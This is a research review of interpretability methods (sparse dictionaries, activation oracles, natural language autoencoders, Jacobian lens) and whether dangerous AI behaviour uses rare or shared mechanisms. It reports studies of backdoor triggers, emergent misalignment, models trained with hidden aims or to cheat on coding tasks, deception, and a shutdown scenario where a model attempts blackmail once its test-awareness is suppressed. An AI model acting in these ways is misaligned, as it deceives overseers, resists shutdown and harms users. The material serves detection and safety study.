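A label's score depends heavily on the texts used to test it. For example, researchers had mislabelled Claude 3.5 Haiku's latent for adding a 6 and a 9 as "sums ending in 5". If the test uses ten texts that activate the latent and ten random ones, the wrong label could easily score 100%, because random text seldom contains a sum. Including 7 + 8 and 2 + 3 among the inactive texts would expose the mistake. Scores for single latents are also noisy. With 20 texts, the score of a label that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so labels that score 85% and 95% may be equally accurate.

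AI labelling is cheap compared with human work. Suppose writing and scoring one label takes 5,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, which is a guess. At the price Karvonen and colleagues give for Claude Opus ($5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens), each label would cost 3 cents. Labelling all 30 million latents in Haiku's transcoder would then cost $900,000, or $90,000 with a model at a tenth of the price. At five minutes per latent, people would need about 1,560 person-years. Even so, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* calls labelling the slowest stage of working with SAEs and the stage where the process becomes less reliable.

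### High scores from largely random dictionaries

A good score might mean that the dictionary has found the network's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by crippling the dictionaries on purpose. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in which some parts had to stay random:

- In the "frozen decoder" version, every latent keeps the random direction it started with.
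- In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, directions can move, but only while their cosine similarity to the random start is at least 0.8.
- In the "frozen encoder" version, the weights that determine when each latent is active stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

If the usual scores measured whether a dictionary had found real features, these versions should have done much worse than ordinary SAEs. They came close on all four measures:

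| Measure | Partly random dictionaries | Fully trained dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Picking out known concepts with single latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The experiment shows that a score of 0.90 is weak evidence of having found the network's own features, because a dictionary whose directions are mostly random can score 0.87. It doesn't show that trained dictionaries are random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still get 36% of its squared length from training. That leaves plenty of room to learn, since two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent should be active, and the label score depends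 only on that.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data in which some of the true features were much rarer than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common. Better labelling can't help with the features that were missed, because they have no latents to label.

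Some scores do distinguish trained dictionaries from untrained or random controls. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained dictionaries for an image model with an untrained one and with random activations. A score that matches latents to concepts people had marked in the images was much lower for both controls, while a common measure of whether each latent has a single meaning hardly changed. But matching requires a list of concepts, and nobody has one for the rare features of a language model.

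### Grouping components, proposing roles and testing them

To explain a circuit, someone has to work out what each component contributes and which components do the same job, in addition to labeling single latents. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave this work to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent started from the components of six published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. For each component, it looked at attention patterns, swapped activations between prompts, revised its hypotheses and tried again, using about 14 tool calls on average.

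The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that saw one fixed batch of results and answered in a single pass. Some of the agreement may come from memory, since Claude listed individual heads and their roles when the researchers asked it about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data. Memory can't explain all of it, because performance dropped substantially when more than 70% of the evidence was scrambled. The published explanations aren't fully reliable. One head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had called a "previous-token head" gave most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

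Haklay and colleagues therefore tested the groupings without using the published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, giving one the other's weights should barely change the model's output. They used these swaps to compute a score between −1 and 1, which is high when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. Across five circuits, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human experts scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups were better than chance but usually scored lower than the experts'. But its results varied a lot between runs, and its best run beat the experts on three of the five circuits. Running an agent many times and keeping the grouping with the highest swap score may therefore work better than relying on one run.

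*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* avoids the memory problem by using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. An agent called HyVE received each circuit, proposed what each component did, and wrote code to test the proposal. It then assigned each component to one of five categories and described the circuit's overall task.

| Model running the agent | Component category correct | Task description correct | Code ran without error | Cost per circuit |
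|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | $0.92 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not priced |

The category scores look less impressive given that always guessing the largest category would be right for 44% of the components. The circuits are also tiny, with about two components on average.

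Proposing hypotheses was easier than testing them. In a sample that people checked by hand, 94% of the hypotheses from each of the three stronger models followed fully from the agent's observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often covered only part of the hypothesis. Newer models will probably make fewer coding errors, but it's less clear that they will design better tests. Two human judges agreed only moderately on whether a test was sound.

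An agent can also get the right answer without testing anything. When the researchers gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, 31 of these tasks with no set procedure, it described as many correctly as HyVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of them and never loaded the model in 4. Guessing from the inputs and outputs often works on a made-up benchmark with simple tasks, but it would be a poor way to find a mechanism that nobody expected.

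On the ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, Claude described eight components correctly and two partly. Gemini, which had described the most toy tasks correctly, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a component that only correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Even at Claude's rate, a larger circuit would leave a lot to check. If each description had an 80% chance of being correct and errors were independent, all the descriptions in a ten-component explanation would be correct about 11% of the time.

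AI systems may also help review such work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents an agent that reruns interpretability research and checks whether the conclusions follow. In research written by other agents, 23.3% of the checks for sufficient justification failed. The reviewing agent tended to give more specific reasons than human experts did, which makes its feedback easier to act on, though specific feedback can still be wrong.

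### Asking another model what an activation means

Some researchers train a language model to translate another model's activations directly into text, without first listing its parts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a model to answer questions about the original's activations. They rescaled an activation, added it to the residual stream at a placeholder token, then asked a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The roughly 1 million training examples include questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text just before or after the activation.

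Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one H100 chip, compared with an estimated 3,844 hours for a transcoder on Gemma 2 9B. The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one test, the model gives hints about a word it must never say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind on three of the four types of test.

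An oracle's errors can be hard to notice. It may base its answer on the question instead of the activation, and according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), its stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree reduces the number of invented answers. Oracles can also miss concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots in which a fine-tuned oracle doesn't report a concept that the activation contains, so a "no" from an oracle can't establish that a dangerous concept is absent.

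Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation $\mathbf h$ into a text $z$, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises

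$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert \mathbf h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2,\qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\mathbf h)$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. Both start by learning from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance, so they have a reconstruction residual too, and it is no smaller than that of many sparse dictionaries.

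Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked it in several ways:

- Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely hurt reconstruction, which suggests that they don't rely on a hidden code.
- Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the change into a vector and added it to the model's activation. The model then switched to a mouse rhyme about half of the time.
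- Descriptions often contained false claims about the input text, and more training didn't reduce the rate. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, as were claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens.
- Agents with an NLA could find the hidden aim of a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data. SAEs didn't reliably help the agents.

A description can also identify an activation without explaining much about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev whose descriptions could be used to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear classifiers were still better at detecting what those activations contained. If only one of 1,000 activations comes from a text about Korean history, the description "Korean history" is enough to find it, but explains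 nothing about what the network is computing there.

Better training removes some of these faults. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training phase that rewards true claims and penalises false ones, which made the descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that long training made NLAs worse at revealing the steps behind a maths answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. A better score on the training objective can therefore come with less useful text, just as better reconstruction in sparse dictionaries can come without better understanding.

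Cost limits how much of a model's activity an NLA can cover. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would cost about $125 at the Opus price. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations before describing them, which would cut this to about $2 for windows of 64 tokens. Averaging preserved information spread over many tokens, but a secret word represented mainly at one position became harder to recover as the window grew.

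Even an accurate NLA describes what the network represents at one point, not how the network computed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs currently can't show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm a model uses. NLAs help researchers label states and find leads, but they don't explain the circuit.

### Whether the tools help to predict behaviour

An explanation of a behaviour should help to predict when that behaviour will change. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to test this. A predictor agent read a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the three tools improved predictions over reading the transcript alone. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. It also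 held after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings.

The tools' output changed some predictions, but it misled the predictor about as much as it helped. It usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour without connecting them. An NLA explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This is a strong negative result for a fairly narrow use. The predictor could read the whole prompt, and a capable model can often guess from that what matters. The tools did help in the earlier tests, where the information was hidden from anyone who saw only the text. They may be most useful for finding what a model knows or suspects but does not say, and least useful for explaining ordinary behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists giving agents internal tools that clearly improve their work as an open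 challenge.

### Whether coverage can rise

Coverage rises only if tested explanations accumulate faster than the network grows. Suppose a model has $N$ mechanisms and researchers have explained a share $c$ of them. The next model has $g$ times as many, and a share $r$ of the old explanations still hold. To keep coverage at $c$, the researchers need

$$cgN-rcN=(g-r)\,cN$$

new explanations, which is $g-r$ times as many as they had for the old model. How large $g$ is depends on the disputed exponent in the quantization model. For a 10% cut in excess loss, $g$ is 3.7 with an exponent of 0.08 and 1.26 with an exponent of 0.46. If half of the old explanations carry over, researchers need 3.2 times as many new ones in the first case and 0.76 times as many in the second. If 90% carry over, they need 2.8 or 0.36 times as many. Reuse therefore saves most of the work only if the number of mechanisms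 grows slowly.

Labelling could probably keep up with either rate. At 3 cents each, labels for 3.7 times as many latents as Haiku's transcoder has would cost about $3.3 million, and prices may fall. Checking is slower. A CHIVE investigation costs 30 to 70 times as much as one of these labels and tests only the effects of the prompt. Human checking is slower still. In the base case, 4 of the 16 hours per explanation were for validation. Even if agents did all the other work, people would need 2,500 person-years to validate a million explanations. Checking only 1 in 20 would cut this to 125 person-years, but if a fifth of the unchecked explanations were wrong, 190,000 errors would remain.

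In the optimistic case, agents will learn to do most of the checking. Many of the failures in 2026 were programming errors, which better models should make less often. Some tests change the prompt or the network and measure what happens, so they don't depend on anyone's judgement. An agent can run these tests overnight and discard the explanations that fail. Tools may also carry over between models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original models without retraining, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. If networks share mechanisms across tasks, each tested explanation will cover more behaviour.

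Sceptics can reply that faster agents don't fill the gaps in the tools. An agent can't label a feature missing from the dictionary or trace a path that begins in an error node, and more runs with the same tools will mostly find the same common features again. An agent may also learn to pass whatever test it is given without giving better explanations, since even a partly random dictionary gets nearly the same label scores as a trained one. Explanations also carry over much more easily to a lightly fine-tuned model than to a new one with more layers and a different architecture.

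The optimistic case already looks strong for labelling common features. For complete mechanisms, it depends on how often agents can explain them correctly, which the 2026 studies don't establish. HyVE and Haklay and colleagues' agent both started from circuits that people had already isolated, in small or well-studied models. To explain more of a leading model, agents would have to succeed on behaviours that nobody had selected for being easy to explain.

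## Whether safety-relevant computation sits in rare or shared mechanisms

Even with capable agents doing the work, researchers will probably explain common features long before rare mechanisms. How much this matters for safety depends on whether a network uses rare or shared mechanisms for the things people worry about, such as deceiving a user, pursuing a goal of its own or deciding whether to refuse a request.

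One hypothesis is that a network uses general mechanisms to produce dangerous behaviour. To lie, for example, it has to represent what is true, what the listener believes and what the listener would do if they believed something else. It needs the same abilities to summarise a novel. If so, an account of the most used mechanisms would already include most of those involved in lying, and different kinds of misbehaviour should involve many of the same features. The rival hypothesis is that dangerous behaviour often comes from mechanisms that hardly ever run. These would be in the unexplained tail, and understanding one of them wouldn't help to find the next.

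A single behaviour can involve both rare and shared mechanisms. In the payment network, the odd phrase is rare, but it works through the same total that the account check uses. Ordinary requests give a total of −1 or +1, and requests with the phrase give 9 or 11. An analyst who understood only the total could notice that something was wrong without knowing what had caused it.

### Why a network might reuse what it has

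Rare behaviour gets few training updates. This is a reason to expect it to reuse existing mechanisms, as well as the reason people usually give for expecting hidden ones. If a behaviour needs planning, a model of the listener and fluent writing, training on a handful of examples is unlikely to produce separate versions of all three. Linking a new condition to abilities the network already has takes much less learning.

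The argument is weaker for behaviour that needs no planning. A fixed response to a fixed phrase takes almost no ability, so a small separate mechanism could produce it. The argument is also weaker for behaviour that training has rewarded many thousands of times, since that is enough training for the network to develop a separate mechanism for it.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

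Some of the best evidence for general machinery comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions in Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, that make the model more likely to say a particular word now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the residual stream at one token position $t$ affects the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$, and averaged over a thousand texts:

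$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial\,\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying the model's output matrix by $J_\ell$ gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance. The researchers argue that this small part works like a global workspace, a neuroscience term for a store of information that many separate processes can read.

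In the experiment that split each concept in two, the model had to think of, say, a sport and then name it. Swapping the small component, a combination of 16 of these directions, redirected the output in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder. But the researchers scaled all the swaps to the same size. A component with 6.5% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so it was scaled up nearly four times as much. The comparison therefore shows that these directions have much more effect for their length, but not that 6% of the variance produces most of the effect at its natural size. Part of the result also follows from the method, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on words.

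The results of a test of silent reasoning are harder to explain away. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify the spider without naming it. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 questions of this kind, the researchers estimated the unspoken step's representation without using the lens, then split it into a part along lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part, which held 10 to 15% of the variance, produced the intended new answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed, so most of the remainder's effect went through the lens part.

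Routine processing seems to bypass the workspace. When asked to name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, the model normally answered Gabriel García Márquez. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace changed the answer to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish despite the same replacement.

Some of the concepts in the workspace are directly relevant to safety. In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for "fake" and related words. The share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell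 from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model's recognition of the test had therefore been one cause of its good behaviour.

An experiment on honesty training gave mixed evidence. The team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for them, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, where the model had to report on work in which an agent had faked a software bug, training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, while the same removal didn't change the untrained model's score. In a second test, where the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing such directions raised it only to 0.23. Some of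 the improvement in the second test must therefore have come through other parts of the model, or through workspace directions outside the chosen list.

The lens also has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to name. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that every plan must pass through the workspace. They note that a model might carry out a sufficiently practised misbehaviour outside it, as it does when continuing a Spanish text.

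### Personas behind emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with wrong advice in eight fields, including health and car maintenance. They then looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o:

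1. They compared each latent's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 candidates from those that had risen most.
2. They added each candidate's direction to the original model's activations and measured how often the answers became malicious, limiting the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
3. They subtracted the directions from the misaligned models to see whether the malicious answers became less common.

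This left ten latents. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. After fine-tuning, its activation rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one. It also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, too little to produce any malicious answers in the main test. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero for misalignment in the main test but was more deceptive in others. So a feature found through one kind of misbehaviour was also some indication of another, as the shared-machinery hypothesis predicts.

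Wang and colleagues suggest that such a feature arises because a model learns many characters from its training text, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening just one of them made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

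The ten explained latents are a tiny fraction of the 2.1 million, but they were enough to raise or lower the rate of misaligned answers. They don't form a single mechanism. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated latents for sarcasm, while those trained on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Strengthening the toxic persona latent led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors. No single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

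Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the search was also easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that reliably produced it, and could compare the model with a slightly earlier version. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so someone reading those 100 descriptions might well have become suspicious. But Wang and colleagues don't know whether the causal tests would work without prompts that produce the behaviour.

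Shared features are also hard to use as alarms. A latent that is active on villains' speech will also be active when a model writes an ordinary crime story. Explaining the latent doesn't tell us whether the model is describing a villain or acting like one.

### Whether different fine-tunes use the same parts

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) describes earlier work in which Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in independently fine-tuned models, and used a direction from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another. Similar directions could still come from different components, so Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far the head moved the original model's activations towards misalignment.

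Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the top fives were random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be below 0.001. The researchers then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
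| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five heads account for most of the misbehaviour in two of the models, but for less than half in the medical one. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. All three models also started from the same weights, so a short fine-tune was unlikely to build entirely different mechanisms in each. The result doesn't show whether misbehaviour that arose another way, such as through long reinforcement learning, would use these heads.

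Haseeb and Tahir cite Arditi and colleagues, who identified a direction in the residual stream that influences whether a model refuses a request. Wang and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that a low-dimensional subspace, which could include more than one direction, can describe such broad behaviour. But even if a single direction controlled every refusal, many separate detectors could feed it. Requests for a weapon design and for a stranger's address might activate it through different detectors, and testing one detector wouldn't reveal a gap in the other. The Circuit Tracing team suspects that labels such as "harmful request" combine latents with different roles, which is consistent with this possibility.

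### Why rare mechanisms are easy to miss

If a dictionary leaves out a feature that has strength $s$ and is active on a share $p$ of tokens, its mean squared error rises by about

$$\Delta = p\,s^2$$

A feature that is active on one token in a million therefore counts 10,000 times less toward the error than an equally strong feature active on one in a hundred. It would have to be 100 times as strong to count equally. This is why concepts below a certain frequency seldom get a latent of their own. The error also doesn't depend on what a feature does, so a rare feature that determines whether a model sabotages a task gets no more weight than an equally rare and equally strong feature that detects a typo.

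Unusual inputs add to the problem. In the disguised malware request, error nodes covered almost all the disguised words, which shows that an explanation can fail at the point where a safety decision begins.

Training can also produce narrow misbehaviour that nobody planted. Wang and colleagues found that an internal version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful without training it to refuse, sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't mentioned it. The model showed no general malice on the other test questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the behaviour is an unintended generalisation from the helpfulness training. They don't report which features caused it, so it may still have used shared ones. But broad tests of character would be a poor way to find a fault this narrow.

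### Planted triggers

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a rare input that makes a model switch to a behaviour someone chose. Backdoors are good test cases because the trigger is arbitrary and researchers know what it does. According to *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), such deliberately trained behaviours can survive standard safety training. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

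In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the triggers had their own mechanisms. They ranked attention heads by how much each one mattered when a real trigger replaced a fake one, and again by how much it mattered when a French or German context replaced an English one. Depending on the model and language, three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, while by chance there would almost always be no overlap. So an arbitrary and very rare input uses ordinary language heads. Lasnier and colleagues note that it is still an open question whether a harmful backdoor would do the same.

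*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Many attention heads in the early layers, none contributing more than about 3% of the effect, gather the trigger words into the last token position. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the last MLP layer turns it into French words, supplying about 63% of the effect. Classifiers that reliably recognise ordinary French text at every layer labelled the signal English through most of the later middle layers and French only at the end. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is encoded at right angles to the usual representation of French, but they call their evidence for this weak because the direction for French is poorly defined in those layers. The signal is still present there, since disrupting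 the last token position at any layer stops the switch.

The model uses shared mechanisms to write French, and the French is easy to see in the output, but the signal that causes it is much harder to recognise before it gets there. Disrupting the whole position also damaged the model's other abilities, so knowing where the signal travels was not enough to isolate it.

### Whether dictionaries found the triggers

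Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the same models to see whether individual latents could detect a trigger or control its effect. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision, $P$) with the share of triggered prompts caught (recall, $R$):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They also varied how much triggered text the dictionaries saw in training. These are the best scores from searches at two layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, whichever type of dictionary reached them:

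| Triggered examples in the dictionary's training data | French, layer 15 | German, layer 15 | French, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The best scores understate the difference. At layer 15, the median score for French across dictionaries of the main type rose from 0.32 to 1.00 as the triggered share went from 0.02% to 1%. A typical dictionary trained on natural text represented the trigger badly, as the rare-mechanism hypothesis predicts.

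A latent that detects a behaviour perfectly may not control it. At layer 15, dictionaries for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream all contained latents with an F1 of 1.00 for French. Switching on latents from the attention and MLP dictionaries almost never produced French. Switching on a latent from the residual stream produced it on 89% of ordinary English prompts, and removing the selected residual-stream latents cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Latents at the very end of the model did not have this control. The output language was already determined by then, so removing latents that tracked it did not change it.

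The dictionaries trained on data without triggers are the closest to a real audit. They learned latents that could switch the model to French on 91% of untriggered prompts and to German on 93%. But when Antoun and colleagues spliced these dictionaries into the model without removing any latents, triggered prompts produced French only 16% of the time and German never. The dictionaries captured the ability to switch languages, but whatever connected the trigger to that ability was apparently left in the reconstruction residual. This is what we would expect if a rare cause feeds a shared mechanism, but it isn't proof, because a generally poor reconstruction could have the same effect.

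The scores also overstate how well an auditor would do. The researchers chose the best latents by testing them on prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't have computed an F1, and would have had to recognise the right latent among tens of thousands from its description.

Larger models may rely more on shared parts. No latent in the 1-billion-parameter model detected both triggers with an F1 of at least 0.8, but in the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared had latents that did.

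### Planted objectives

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the Jacobian lens to two models with misaligned aims. One, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, was trained on invented documents about cheating on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began its reply. It showed almost none of these words in a clean version of the model. The words did not appear on requests that didn't involve code.

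This looks like a detected intention, but the words may partly reflect the documents the model had read, since they were already common after it read them and before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then strengthened them and later safety training weakened them, which suggests a connection with the behaviour.

The other model came from an auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues, who had trained it to seek high scores from a flawed scoring system and to hide this aim from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 lens words even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?", and never in a comparison model without the aim. Neither word appeared with an older method, the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix directly to the activations of earlier layers. In both models, though, the researchers knew which words would be suspicious. A word's presence also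 doesn't show that the misbehaviour depends on it.

### How far planted cases carry over

Planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant one behaviour using many similar examples, so the change stands out against the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues make this point about their own fine-tunes. An aim that forms gradually over a long and varied training run might be spread across many small changes, and there might be no earlier version of the model clearly without the aim to compare with.

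In other respects planted triggers could be harder. Their designers choose an arbitrary phrase, whereas a condition that arises in normal training would probably mean something, such as "nobody is checking this output", and the network may already represent it for other reasons. A planted trigger also has to appear often enough for the model to learn it. Antoun and colleagues found in early tests that a trigger included in 50 of the Apertus models' training conversations, each repeated twice, didn't work reliably. They think this may be because there were too few examples. If models generally need more examples than that to learn a rare condition, isolated and completely arbitrary mechanisms should be uncommon in networks that nobody has tampered with.

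The current evidence best fits a mixed account. The behaviours that researchers have traced, from switching language to giving malicious advice, mostly use shared mechanisms, but the conditions that trigger them can be rare and poorly represented. Detecting a behaviour should therefore be easier than finding what triggered it, and monitoring can catch misbehaviour without predicting when it will occur. The evidence for shared mechanisms is stronger than the evidence for rare triggers, partly because researchers study what their tools can detect.

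### Observations that would favour either view

The most direct test would be to fix a list of suspicious features now and check it against misbehaviours that people later discover by other means. If the list identifies most of them, and removing the listed features makes the misbehaviour less common, then shared mechanisms produce much of it. If nearly every new case can only be explained with new features, rare mechanisms matter more. The list must be fixed before the cases are known because, with millions of latents, someone can always find a few that fit a known case.

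Another test would follow one misbehaviour through a long training run. The workspace results suggest that a new behaviour may at first depend on concepts the model could name and later become automatic. If the misbehaviour's signature in the workspace fades while the misbehaviour continues, understanding the shared mechanisms will protect less against practised misbehaviour than against newly planned misbehaviour. If the signature stays, and removing it still stops the misbehaviour, there is much less reason to worry that practised misbehaviour will escape this protection.

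Researchers could also train dictionaries on text from rare but dangerous conditions, as O'Neill and colleagues did with medical text. Any change of training text produces some new latents, so finding them would be little evidence on its own. They would support the rare-mechanism view if they changed what the model did in dangerous situations in ways that a broad dictionary's features couldn't explain. If they were finer versions of known features, that would be evidence against the view.

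## What an incomplete explanation can support

Nobody knows yet how much dangerous behaviour depends on rare mechanisms, so anyone who uses interpretability to argue that a model is safe has to rely on a partial explanation of its computation. They can still show that a dangerous mechanism exists, as with GPT-4o's "toxic persona" latent, but it is much harder to show that none exists. If a search finds no dangerous mechanism, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed.

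### What a failed search is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance, $p$, that a model contains some dangerous mechanism. If the mechanism is there, a search finds it with probability $d$, the detection rate. If it isn't, the search raises a false alarm with probability $f$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the mechanism is present is then

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)},\qquad P(\text{present}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

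| Detection rate | Present, if the search finds nothing | Present, after an alarm ($f$ = 1%) | Present, after an alarm ($f$ = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 5% | 85% | 98% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 92% |

A search that would find only one such mechanism in ten can still give strong evidence when it does find one, provided false alarms are rare. Researchers can identify false alarms by changing the suspected mechanism and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. A search that finds nothing gives them no candidate to test, and at a 10% detection rate it lowers the probability that such a mechanism is present only from 10% to about 9%.

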